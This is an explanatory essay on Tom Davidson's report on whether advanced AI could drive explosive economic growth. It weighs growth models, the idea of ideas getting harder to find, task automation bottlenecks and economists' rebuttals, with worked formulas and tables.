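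Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so if population and technology were unrelated, their rankings would match perfectly less than 1% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but a third factor could have shaped both rankings. A large landmass supports more people and also tends to have more varied climates and more plants and animals to domesticate. Five cases are too few to separate these influences statistically. Davidson lists the search for better explanations as a topic for further research.

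A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences were. Technology could have grown slightly faster or vastly faster in the larger regions and produced the same ranking, so it can't be used to estimate Roodman's B or date a future explosion. Kremer's test is decent evidence that population mattered, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether world growth rose smoothly.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

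If the feedback did speed up growth, something has since interrupted it. Davidson compares the recent pause in acceleration with earlier ones by how much the economy expanded during each. World output increased only 1.7-fold during a slow period from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, and not at all between 1200 and 1400. Between 1970 and 2020 it increased 5.4-fold. By Roodman's equation, an expansion of that size should have made growth about two and a half times as fast. In the richest countries, the pause has lasted about 120 years, during which their economies grew 10- to 15-fold. Davidson takes this as weak evidence that the pause has a systematic cause.

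His preferred explanation is the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families that began in developed countries around 1880. Until then, higher output had allowed more children to survive. Afterwards, people had fewer children even as they grew richer, so higher output no longer led to faster population growth. The timing fits quite well. Growth of income per person in the richest countries stopped accelerating around 1900. World population growth peaked only in 1968, and world output has fallen behind Roodman's model since about 1970.

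Another possibility is that ideas became harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, whose work Davidson cites, estimate from twentieth-century data that φ, a measure of how much existing ideas help people find new ones, is −2.1. At that value, each time technology doubles, the same percentage growth requires more than eight times as much research. This increase might have ended the acceleration even if family size had not changed.

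Davidson argues that it probably didn't, because in various growth models the feedback is strong enough to overcome it. A simple version shows why. Let output be Y = A × L^(1−s), where A is technology, L is population and s measures the importance of land and other fixed inputs. If population expands until income per person is back at subsistence, output is proportional to population, and so population is proportional to A^(1/s). Assuming that a constant fraction of people do research, the equation for technology given earlier becomes

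growth rate of A = c × A^(1/s + φ − 1)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive. For φ = −2.1, this requires s, the importance of land in production, to be below about 0.32. In twentieth-century industrial economies s was much lower than that, so growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output. When population no longer depends on output, the 1/s term drops out of the exponent, and growth stops accelerating for any φ below 1.

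The argument is weaker for farming societies. If land's exponent is a third, growth doesn't quite accelerate, and the feedback can't explain the earlier acceleration unless ideas used to be easier to find. Garfinkel found a similar problem with Kremer's model, which may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data.

Roodman also notes that if population growth now sustains steady growth in incomes, American income growth should have slowed, because the country's population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Income growth probably held up because rich countries have put a rising share of their resources into research, but that share can't rise forever.

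### Starting from today's growth rate

Davidson also corrected Roodman's projected explosion date, because the fitted equation starts from growth of about 7% a year instead of the actual 3–3.5%. The table applies the formula 1/(Bg) to several starting growth rates, keeping Roodman's B and ignoring random shocks.

| Growth in 2019 | Years until infinite output | Growth passes 30% in about |
|---|---|---|
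| 7% (implied by the model) | 26 | 2039 |
| 3.5% | 52 | 2065 |
| 3% | 60 | 2073 |
| 2% | 91 | 2104 |

Halving the starting growth rate doubles the time until the explosion. Starting from the actual rate of 3–3.5% therefore delays the explosion by 26 to 35 years. Starting from 2%, about the long-run growth rate of income per person in the richest countries, delays it until after 2100.

Davidson built a fuller correction, which he calls both the "growth multiplier" and the "growth differences" model. It keeps the tendency of growth to rise as the economy expands, but it starts from the current growth rate and allows for a correlation between growth in neighbouring periods. The median date for 30% growth moves from 2043 to 2082, a slightly longer delay than the simple formula gives. The 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870, compared with 2034 to 2065 in Roodman's version. Giving less weight to older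 data moves the median to about 2090.

Davidson admits that his model is less theoretically principled than Roodman's, but he trusts it more as a forecast from past data alone. Neither model includes the demographic transition. Someone who thinks that smaller families broke the feedback, and that only advanced AI could restore it, would have to add the time until that technology arrives to the forecast. In Davidson's example, a 30-year wait moves the median to about 2110.

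## Davidson's argument that AI could restart accelerating growth

If smaller families ended the acceleration of growth, anything that made the workforce expand with output again could restart it. Davidson argues that advanced AI could do this because a company could get another AI worker just by paying for one. He illustrates the argument with a toy scenario in which Google announces tomorrow that it has built robots that can do any human job at lower cost. He calls the scenario extreme, but chose it because it is easy to represent in growth models.

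### How AI workers would close the loop

In Kremer's feedback loop, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. The demographic transition broke the link between output and population, so extra output raised incomes instead of increasing the number of people.

In the robot scenario, total labour is the sum of human and AI labour. People can spend output on building AI workers, as they now spend it on other machines, and assign some of those workers to research. The loop then runs from ideas to output to AI workers and back to ideas.

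The new loop might also avoid limits that held back the old one. Davidson discusses a 2001 model by Chad Jones in which each child takes up a fixed amount of its parents' time, so population can grow only so fast, even if rich people want large families. In a 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster technical progress leads parents to have fewer, better-educated children, which slows progress again. Neither limit would apply to AI workers, since they would be manufactured.

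Davidson accepts that this is partly a claim that "this time is different", since AI research would have to be far more productive than the average research of the past century. But he also thinks an expanding workforce would have the same effect as before 1900. That comparison depends on the old feedback loop having driven growth, and there is little evidence of this for the centuries before 1500. He therefore also makes the case with models of modern growth.

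### AI as capital that needs no workers

In those models, capital has diminishing returns because extra machines, such as laptops, need people to use them. An AI system could replace both the laptop and its user, so investment could keep raising output without more people.

If machines could do all the work and nothing else were scarce, doubling capital would double output. Output would then be Y = A × K, and its growth rate would be

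g = sA − d + growth rate of A

where s is the share of output that people invest and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose investment equals 6% of the capital stock, 5% of the stock wears out and technology improves by 2% a year. Output grows by 3%. After about 86 years, better technology has raised investment to 33% of the capital stock, and output grows by 30%.

This example follows a model by the economist William Nordhaus that Davidson cites. Growth accelerates even though research doesn't speed up and technology improves at a steady rate. The growth rate rises without limit but never becomes infinite, so the objection that explosive models predict infinite output doesn't apply here.

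The result changes if land or some other input stays fixed. If capital has an exponent of α in production, technology makes capital more productive, and the number of workers is constant, long-run growth is α/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. With α at 0.4, roughly capital's share of income today, the multiple is 0.67. If machines replaced all human labour and α rose to 0.9, the multiple would be 9. With technology improving by 1% a year, growth would jump from 0.7% to 9% and stay there.

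Whether such a jump passes 30% depends on how fast the machines improve. Davidson describes a 2001 model by Hanson in which computer productivity doubles every two years, and replacing all labour with computers raises growth from 4.3% to 45%. But growth can keep accelerating despite a fixed input only if technology itself improves faster and faster.

### The condition for acceleration

A model that includes both production and research gives a precise condition for this. Let output be

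Y = A × X^(1−b) × W^b

where A is technology, X stands for accumulable inputs such as machines and AI workers, and W stands for inputs that stay fixed, such as land. The exponent b is the share of fixed inputs in production. In a competitive economy, it is also the share of income that goes to their owners. Let technology improve according to

dA/dt = δ × A^φ × R^λ

where R is research effort and δ is a constant. As before, φ measures how far existing ideas help people to find new ones. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work: at 1, twice the research effort brings twice the progress, and at 0.5 it brings only 41% more. People spend a constant share of output on research, so R is proportional to Y.

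Suppose output grows at a steady rate g. People also invest a constant share of output in X, so X grows at the rate g too. If g_A is the growth rate of technology, the production equation gives

g = g_A + (1−b) × g

and therefore g_A = b × g. Output grows 1/b times as fast as technology, which makes it proportional to A^(1/b). Research effort is proportional to the same quantity. Putting this into the research equation and dividing both sides by A gives

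g_A = constant × A^(λ/b + φ − 1)

Because A keeps rising, g_A can stay constant only if the exponent is exactly zero. If the exponent is negative, growth fades. If it is positive, growth accelerates. When φ is below 1, a positive exponent means that

λ/(1−φ) > b

The left side is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The right side is the drag from inputs that don't expand. The algebra is the same as for the farming societies discussed earlier, except that investment in machines replaces births.

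Appendix C of the Open Philanthropy report contains the same condition in several notations:

| Model | Condition in Appendix C | How the symbols correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer's model of population and ideas | α > 1 − λ/(1−φ) | α = 1−b |
| Roodman's model with several inputs | α + β > −φ/(1−φ) | α + β = 1−b and λ = 1 |
| Capital replaces labour in production and research | ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ | η = 1, β = λ and 1−α = b |

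Each row of the table reduces to λ/(1−φ) > b. The proofs at the end of the report give a different final formula for Kremer's model, α > (1−λ)/(1−φ). This is a misprint, since the inequality just before it, λ > (1−α)(1−φ), agrees with the table.

### Whether harder ideas would stop the loop

Assuming that λ is 1, Bloom and his colleagues estimate that φ is −2.1, one of the more pessimistic values. The ratio λ/(1−φ) is then 1/3.1, so growth accelerates only if the share of fixed inputs is below about 0.32, the same threshold as for farming societies.

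The table shows what happens when technology doubles. The third column gives the rise in output, and therefore in research effort, once the accumulable inputs have caught up. The fourth gives the rise in research effort needed to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

| What stays fixed | Share b | Rise in output and research effort | Rise in effort needed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
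| Human labour, with about 60% of income | 0.6 | 3.2-fold | 8.6-fold | Slows |
| Inputs exactly at the threshold | 0.32 | 8.6-fold | 8.6-fold | Stays constant |
| Only land and similar inputs | 0.1 | 1,024-fold | 8.6-fold | Accelerates |

Davidson assumes a share of 0.1 for land and similar inputs, but the result doesn't depend on the exact figure. With a share of 0.2, effort would still rise 32-fold. He also derives a φ of −3 from Bloom's data for Roodman's model. This lowers the threshold to 0.25 but doesn't change either conclusion.

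The first row makes the condition look easier for today's economy to meet than it is. It assumes that spending more on research always buys proportionally more of it, but while people do the research, some of the extra money only raises the pay of a limited number of scientists. Appendix C has a stricter version in which production and research both use a mixture of capital and human labour. With φ at −2 and capital's share at 40% in each, the condition requires 0.4/0.6 to exceed 3, but it is only 0.67. Capital's share would have to exceed 75% in both activities, which Davidson considers unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by 2100. The economist Phil Trammell found an error in the proof of this version, and the report links to his corrected proof.

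AI that replaced human workers would therefore help growth accelerate by shrinking the share of inputs that stay fixed and by letting people turn output into research effort without training more scientists. This is a good answer to the objection that ideas are getting harder to find, at least if AI replaces nearly everyone. It doesn't show how fast growth would become, because the condition determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down. An economy just past the threshold could accelerate very slowly, or reach physical limits before growth reached 30% a year.

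The theory behind the condition also has little direct evidence. Davidson concedes that modern growth has not been a test of it, since the workforce no longer expands with output. Comparing countries can't test it either, because ideas cross borders. He cites Chad Jones's remark that Belgium's growth doesn't come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians.

### Automating research without production

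In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (the Chad Jones mentioned above) modelled a case in which AI takes over research while people still do most other work. Machines do all the research in their model, but human labour limits production, so the fixed share b is 1. If λ is also 1, growth accelerates only if φ is above zero. At Bloom's estimate of φ, growth would eventually slow down, even with fully automated research.

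Davidson agrees that this could happen but still expects automated research to lead to explosive growth. His main reason is that finding ways to automate a job is itself research, so AIs that can do research could go on to automate production. He also points out that progress is easier in some fields than in others. Bloom and his colleagues put φ at 0.8 for computer hardware, and data from a 2020 study by Tamay Besiroglu give 0.85 for machine-learning software.

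These two fields matter because they determine how cheaply people can build and run AI systems. In another toy model, half of all capital goes to improving technology in general and half to making investment in AI systems more efficient. If φ is above zero in the second activity, the number of AI systems grows faster and faster, until there are enough of them to outweigh the difficulty of finding ideas elsewhere. This would not happen if hardware and software reached their limits before the extra AI systems had much effect on the wider economy.

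Appendix C indicates that automating production but not research would accelerate growth only if φ were above 1 or production had no fixed input such as land.

### Conditions weaker than full automation

Machines don't have to match people at everything for capital to drive growth. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. The standard formula for combining capital and labour, here with equal weights, is

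F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table holds labour at 1 and increases capital.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with capital at 1 | At 100 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2, because capital is useful only in combination with labour. With an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling and eventually rises almost in proportion to capital. Any elasticity above 1 means that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can replace any human worker. People may still be very useful, but growth no longer depends on adding more of them. If the elasticity exceeds 1 in both production and research, the economy eventually behaves as if machines did all the work, and the condition derived above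 applies.

A single elasticity for the whole economy is crude, since AI may learn to translate documents long before it learns to repair roofs. Aghion and his co-authors instead divided production into many tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half the tasks, displaced workers move to the other half, capital builds up in the automated tasks, and output grows faster for a while. Further gains then depend more and more on the tasks that people still do, and growth falls back to its earlier rate, though the economy stays larger than it would have been.

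To keep growth higher, people would have to automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. For growth to keep accelerating, that fraction would have to rise. If they automated half of the remaining tasks in one year, two-thirds in the next and three-quarters in the year after, machines would do 50%, then 83% and then 96% of all tasks. The model assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, so the real boost would be smaller.

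Davidson gives most weight to the task-based model when judging what level of AI would be enough. He concludes that AI would have to greatly speed up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technologies to use. His rough benchmark is a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top-quality employee could do remotely. He expects such AI to lead quickly to the necessary robots, but says his reasons lie outside the report.

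### Why 2% growth is not a safe default

Davidson responds to those who might distrust these models and expect growth to continue as it has for 150 years. He argues that most models that explain technical progress produce steady growth only under a knife-edge condition, meaning one that must hold exactly.

In a 1962 model by Marvin Frankel, for example, workers become more productive as they get more capital, because they have better equipment and firms learn by using it. Growth is steady only if doubling capital per worker exactly doubles each worker's productivity. If productivity rose 1.9-fold, growth would fade, and if it rose 2.1-fold, output would become infinite at a finite date. Solow said that one "would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect that kind of luck. A 1988 model by Robert Lucas similarly produces steady growth only if someone who knows twice as much learns exactly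 twice as fast.

Easy discoveries run out, which slows research, while existing knowledge makes researchers more productive. Because these two effects have different causes, Davidson argues that an exact balance between them would be a coincidence, like breaking one tennis player's arm and the other's leg and finding that the injuries cancel out.

In 2007 Jakub Growiec, who later reviewed the report, proved that a wide class of models needs a condition of this kind. Some exact conditions are plausible, though. Doubling all the factories, workers and land should double output almost exactly, because the new factories can copy the old ones. Peretto's model, in which new firms keep growth steady, may also contain a hidden exact condition. Peretto confirmed to Davidson that the model would not produce exponential growth if firms' fixed costs rose with the 0.9 power of technology instead of in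 direct proportion.

The difficulty of explaining steady growth weakens the presumption that 2% growth will last, but it doesn't favour explosive growth over a slowdown. Even if nobody can explain it, 150 years of steady growth is still evidence that it will continue. Davidson gives about a 25% chance that income per person in the richest countries will keep growing by about 2% a year until 2100, even if population growth slows.

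Semi-endogenous models, which Davidson favours, avoid most of the difficulty when explaining past growth, because population did grow roughly exponentially. Without advanced AI, they point to stagnation. Davidson cites estimates by John Fernald and Chad Jones that 58% of American growth since 1950 came from a rising share of people doing research, and another 20% from better education. Neither the research share nor education levels can rise forever. A 2017 projection by Peter Kruse-Andersen puts average growth in income per person at only 0.45% a year to 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth. Davidson therefore concludes that both stagnation and explosive growth are plausible.

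### What remains if every model is wrong

Readers who trust none of the models can still accept the "ignorance story", that growth has risen greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands. To rule out another large rise, they would have to show either that sufficiently capable AI won't arrive this century or that every model in which it causes explosive growth is wrong. Davidson thinks either would be hard to show without understanding what drives growth. People in 1600 probably couldn't have imagined the industrial processes that later raised growth, but they would have been wrong to conclude that nothing could raise it.

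This is a good reason not to put the chance at zero, but it doesn't establish how far above zero the chance should be. Growth rose tenfold about twice in the past 10,000 years, which gives about a 2% chance of another such rise in any 80 years if the rises are spread evenly. Davidson points out that the second rise took far less time than the first, which would make another one more likely, but two cases are very little to extrapolate from. He gives the ignorance story some weight but relies more on the feedback between people and ideas.

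### From "above 10%" to "about 30%"

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10% in the main text of the Open Philanthropy report and at about 30% in Appendix G. The figures differ because he multiplies lower bounds for two probabilities in the main text and his best guesses for the same two probabilities in the appendix.

| | Main text | Appendix G |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient AI arrives in time | Above 30% | About 45% |
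| Such AI then causes explosive growth | Above 1/3 | About 60% |
| Both | Above 10% | About 27% |

He also assigns a 2% chance to explosive growth by other means, such as computer emulations of human brains, if sufficient AI does not arrive in time. This adds about one percentage point, bringing the total to 28%, which he rounds to 30%.

The 45% is Davidson's estimate of the chance of a virtual worker by 2080, which he reached by weighting several forecasts of AI progress. He chose 2080 because growth might take a couple of decades to reach 30% even with such AI, although he expects it to take only years.

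Davidson's 60% combines an 80% chance that the AI would tend to cause explosive growth with a 75% chance that no unforeseen obstacle would prevent it. For the 80%, he started from his confidence in theories that treat ideas as the source of growth, raised it to 90% because several other models give the same result, then subtracted ten points in case none of the models works when machines can replace people entirely. That deduction looks small, because economists designed the models for economies that need workers. He admits he did very little research on obstacles, but writes that 60% may be too low and that he would have said about 75% if he had not split the question up.

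All these numbers are judgements, not statistical estimates. Davidson writes that on a different day his overall figure might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He regards only the claim that the chance exceeds 10% as robust. The estimates also leave out the possibility that civilization collapses. In the same appendix, he puts the chance that income per person grows by less than 1.5% a year at about 40%, so he considers slow growth more likely than explosive growth.

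Other forecasters put the chance of explosive growth far lower. In a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and colleagues, the experts' combined forecast was for world income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. No expert gave more than a 10% chance that growth would average above 6%, and the curves that best fit their answers imply a chance of explosive growth well below 1%. Of the evidence from forecasters who expect recent trends to continue, Davidson considers this survey the most compelling against explosive growth. But the experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, and nobody showed them the long-run data or asked them about advanced AI.

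The survey also asked about average growth, which can be low even if growth explodes late in the period. If income per person grew by 2% a year for 70 years and then by 30% a year for 10 years, the average over the 80 years would be about 5% a year.

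## How tasks that resist automation limit growth

Davidson gave sufficiently capable AI about a 60% chance of causing explosive growth. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report and had co-written the task-based model Davidson relied on, thought 30% growth very unlikely, mainly because he believed the activities people are worst at improving determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

### Why fast-improving sectors shrink

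Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. When a sector becomes much more productive, its prices fall. Unless people want far more of its product, they spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things that have hardly become easier to make. The next improvement in the fast-improving sector then adds less to total output than the last one did.

Jones gives the example of maize. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois set a record by harvesting 3.5 million pounds in 12 hours with one combine. Such machines made maize cheap, and agriculture fell from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent. If farming is 2% of the economy, a 30% rise in farm output adds only about 0.6% to GDP.

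Computing is an even better test. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share fell even as computer use grew, because prices fell faster.

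Suppose people spend half their income on a sector whose output grows by 30% a year and half on one whose output grows by 2%. Total output grows by 16% at first. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, spending on the fast sector relative to the slow one halves each time its relative output doubles. After ten years, the fast sector produces 14 times as much as at the start but receives only 8% of spending, and total growth is about 4%. After 20 years, it receives less than 1% of spending, and total growth is 2.2%, although the fast sector is still growing by 30% a year.

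### Making half of all tasks infinitely productive

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to AI. In their task-based model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. With equally important tasks, the earlier formula for combining capital and labour becomes

Y = (average of Y_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

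and Y_i is the amount of task i that people or machines perform. Let every Y_i start at 1, so that output is 1 too. Then suppose AI makes a share a of the tasks infinitely productive. Because ρ is negative, infinity raised to the power ρ is zero. The automated tasks therefore add nothing to the average, which falls from 1 to 1−a, and output becomes

Y = (1−a)^(1/ρ) = (1−a)^(σ/(σ−1))

The exponent is negative, so output rises, but only to a finite level.

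Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed about how high that level is. Jones wrote that with "the usual bottleneck parameter", making half of all tasks infinitely productive raises income per person by only 50%. Davidson replied that a standard value of ρ is −1/2 (σ = 2/3). The exponent is then −2, so output quadruples. If σ is 1/2, the exponent is −1 and output doubles. Jones didn't state his value, but a 50% rise requires a σ of about 0.37.

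| Elasticity σ | Output after automating half of tasks | After 90% | After 99% | Years of 30% growth from the first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.37 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 5.3 |

Even Davidson's fourfold rise would sustain 30% growth for only about five years. He accepted that bottlenecks would then appear, and asked whether a growing population of AIs could turn to other work that people still value, such as inventing radical life extension or controlling construction robots. At his elasticity, raising the automated share of tasks from half to 90% multiplies output by another 25, enough for 12 more years of 30% growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, the same increase in automation only doubles output. Davidson's case therefore depends on AI continuing to take over new tasks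 quickly, especially if the elasticity is low.

The available estimates favour Jones's figure. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to interchange. But economists made these estimates from fairly modest changes in wages and prices, and nobody has observed an economy in which half of all tasks became almost free.

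The formula also assumes that everyone stays in their old job. If people did all the tasks at first, and those in the automated half moved to the other half, each remaining task would have twice as many workers. Total output would double again, raising Jones's 1.5 to 3 and Davidson's 4 to 8. The multipliers in the table therefore understate the eventual gain from replacing workers, though retraining them could take years.

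It is easier to measure what tasks cost than to count them. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, making them infinitely productive multiplies output by (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity (σ) of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by only 0.9%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 19% (they give 18%).

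A later article by Charles Jones gives the same 19% figure for a much larger change. AI replaces half of all inputs in this calculation, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the article. The formula gives 19% for half the economy only if the elasticity is about 0.2, less than a third of Davidson's value. The post concludes that AI will add only modestly to growth for a decade or two.

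### Limits that full automation would leave in place

AI that could do every task would remove the bottleneck of human labour, but Benjamin Jones doubted that this would be enough for the economy to grow by 30% a year. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but a million more of them won't get anyone across town sooner, and may cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires inventing a faster vehicle. He made the same point about mending a broken bone and eating a nice meal, which belong to large sectors of the economy. Growth that fast would therefore need very rapid innovation as well as many more machines.

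Innovation takes time because researchers have to test their ideas. Jones argued that infinitely many theories fit any set of facts, so even a brilliant AI would need new data to choose between them. If it needed a larger particle collider, the result would take years. Davidson didn't address this point in his replies, though it applies to his own example of life extension, since it is hard to confirm quickly that a treatment adds decades to people's lives. Experiments in software can take seconds, so the delay would vary greatly between fields.

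Energy, materials and land would also remain scarce. Davidson treats them as a fixed input that earns about a tenth of income, and growth can still accelerate in his calculation. However, his formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between fixed inputs and everything else, so enough machines can always make up for a shortage of land. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinite quantities of everything else would raise output only tenfold, which is about nine years of growth at 30%. Output could rise further only if technology also made the scarce resources more productive. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about natural resources that evidence on capital and labour can't settle.

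Jones also thought construction and replacement would be too slow. Air travel took over from horses only after people had built airports and supply chains and learned new skills. At 30% growth, owners would almost certainly have to install new equipment throughout the economy and scrap the old just as fast.

Davidson replied that incomes could rise substantially without much new infrastructure. AIs could provide medical advice, teaching, therapy and legal work over existing networks, and coach plumbers and factory workers on the job. He noted that some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world output per person. If AI brought everyone up to that level in 18 years, output would grow by 30% a year.

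Jones answered that services would run into Baumol's problem as soon as they became abundant, because prices fall when quantities rise. Davidson thought top-quality expertise was so scarce that output could rise a great deal before that happened. His example of rich consumers is weaker, since they spend on large houses, private travel and other people's time, which AI could not supply to everyone without a great deal of building. Jones added that most countries fail to adopt existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. Davidson thought that a shortage of skills also keeps poor countries poor, and that AI could supply those skills directly.

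Regulation might stop AI from replacing doctors or lawyers even where AI did the job better. Davidson suggested that AIs could do most of the work while a qualified person approved it. He thought places with looser rules would prosper and others would copy them. Jones replied that if human approval is really necessary, it becomes the new bottleneck.

Workers who could lose their jobs may also resist automation. Jones mentioned pilots and the owners of airliners, doctors, lawyers, and government employees with powerful unions. Governments already struggle to manage such conflicts at ordinary growth rates. Davidson agreed that resistance could significantly delay explosive growth but doubted that it could prevent it for good. He argued that if even one region let AI and robots automate its economy, other regions would follow or the first would come to dominate world output. This is a reasonable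 argument that explosive growth would eventually happen, but it does little to establish when, and a delay of several decades could push it past 2100.

Davidson thinks such limits are less than 50% likely to prevent 30% growth, though this is a loose judgement because he had done little research on obstacles.

### What past automation implies about speed

Neither man had data on how quickly machines take over difficult tasks. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this for the United States since 1950, in a paper they still describe as preliminary. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". In their model, people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines once machines are cheaper.

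National accounts provide output, capital and wages, but no statistics record the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which implies that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

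The economists then separated the sources of growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional capital and labour don't explain:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × gap

The gap is the difference between how fast machines and people improve at their respective tasks. In private business since 1950, productivity has grown by 1.2% a year, capital's share has averaged 35%, and the estimated gap is at least 3.6 percentage points. The gap therefore accounts for about 1.3 points of growth, which leaves a baseline close to zero. People have hardly improved at their own tasks, and nearly all the growth came from giving more tasks to machines that kept improving. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened.

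These results depend heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If the true automation rate were half as high, the gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic".

The forward-looking version of the model adds research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and higher output funds more research. The elasticity is set at 0.3 and φ at −2, which means that ideas get harder to find. The simulations use two different rates of machine improvement.

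| Machines improve | Growth at the start | Later growth | Income compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as in private business since 1950 | 2.0% | 2.5% by 2075 | 13% higher in 2060 |
| As fast as in the computer industry | 4.2% | 9.6% in 2040 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the slow simulation, growth rises gradually, and its path until the end of this century is almost the same whether or not machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth eventually explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Slow growth in the coming decades therefore wouldn't show which outcome to expect.

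The fast simulation gives explosive growth well within Davidson's time frame. If every task can eventually be automated, income becomes infinite before 2060, so growth must pass 30% before then. Weak links slow this explosion, which takes about 40 years, but don't prevent it. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe the present economy well.

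Jones and Tonetti also consider an intermediate case, in which the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. The long-run result then depends on the strength of the feedback loop:

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1−s))

Here θ_L and θ_K measure how much new ideas improve people and machines at their tasks, and s is capital's long-run share of income. The ratio λ/(1−φ) also appears in Davidson's condition for acceleration. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, even with a constant population, and settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times the rate of population growth if Φ is below 1.

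The slow simulation has a Φ of 0.95, so with population growing by 1% a year, income growth eventually reaches 19%. Capital's long-run share is 36% in this case. If it were 38%, Φ would exceed 1 and growth would explode. In the data, capital's share was already 42% in 2023. The model is therefore much more informative about the next few decades than about whether growth ever explodes.

Even the near-term figures have changed as the paper was revised. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a February 2026 talk on the paper, gives a gap between machines and people of 5 points and a delay of 75 years before explosive growth. By May, Charles Jones's (2026) slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, showed the fast simulation reaching 13% growth in 2040 instead of 9.6%. Jones concluded that growth could explode, but slowly, and pointed out that self-driving cars were still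 spreading more than 20 years after an early government-sponsored race in 2005.

### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

Critics have mostly questioned whether past automation is a good guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model leaves out several things that could speed up growth. In the model, one general stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but real firms would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI systems improving their successors. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that companies can accumulate.

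The suggestion about digital workers would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task. The outcome depends on how soon machines become good enough at the hardest tasks. Targeted research could speed this up, but firms have always had reasons to automate their most expensive work, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects those efforts. Coey acknowledges that proposing extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

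In the personal blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor attributes the disagreement to timing. He expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, but reads Jones's assumptions as delaying this until the 2040s or later. He therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation. He argues that the low elasticity between tasks stops mattering once no weak link involves human labour.

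This agrees with the model's result for full automation, as long as companies can build more of everything that production needs. The blogger expects energy to remain a limit, and a low elasticity would still matter for energy. His date for capable robots is a personal forecast, based partly on rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete. He assumes this progress will carry over to physical work.

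Explosive growth may be possible even if the last tasks are automated slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy that automates tasks by accumulating data. When the economy moves toward full automation, the share of tasks that people do falls ever more slowly, following a power law. When the model also includes capital accumulation, growth still explodes, while wages stagnate in the long run.

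## How economists reviewed and answered the reports

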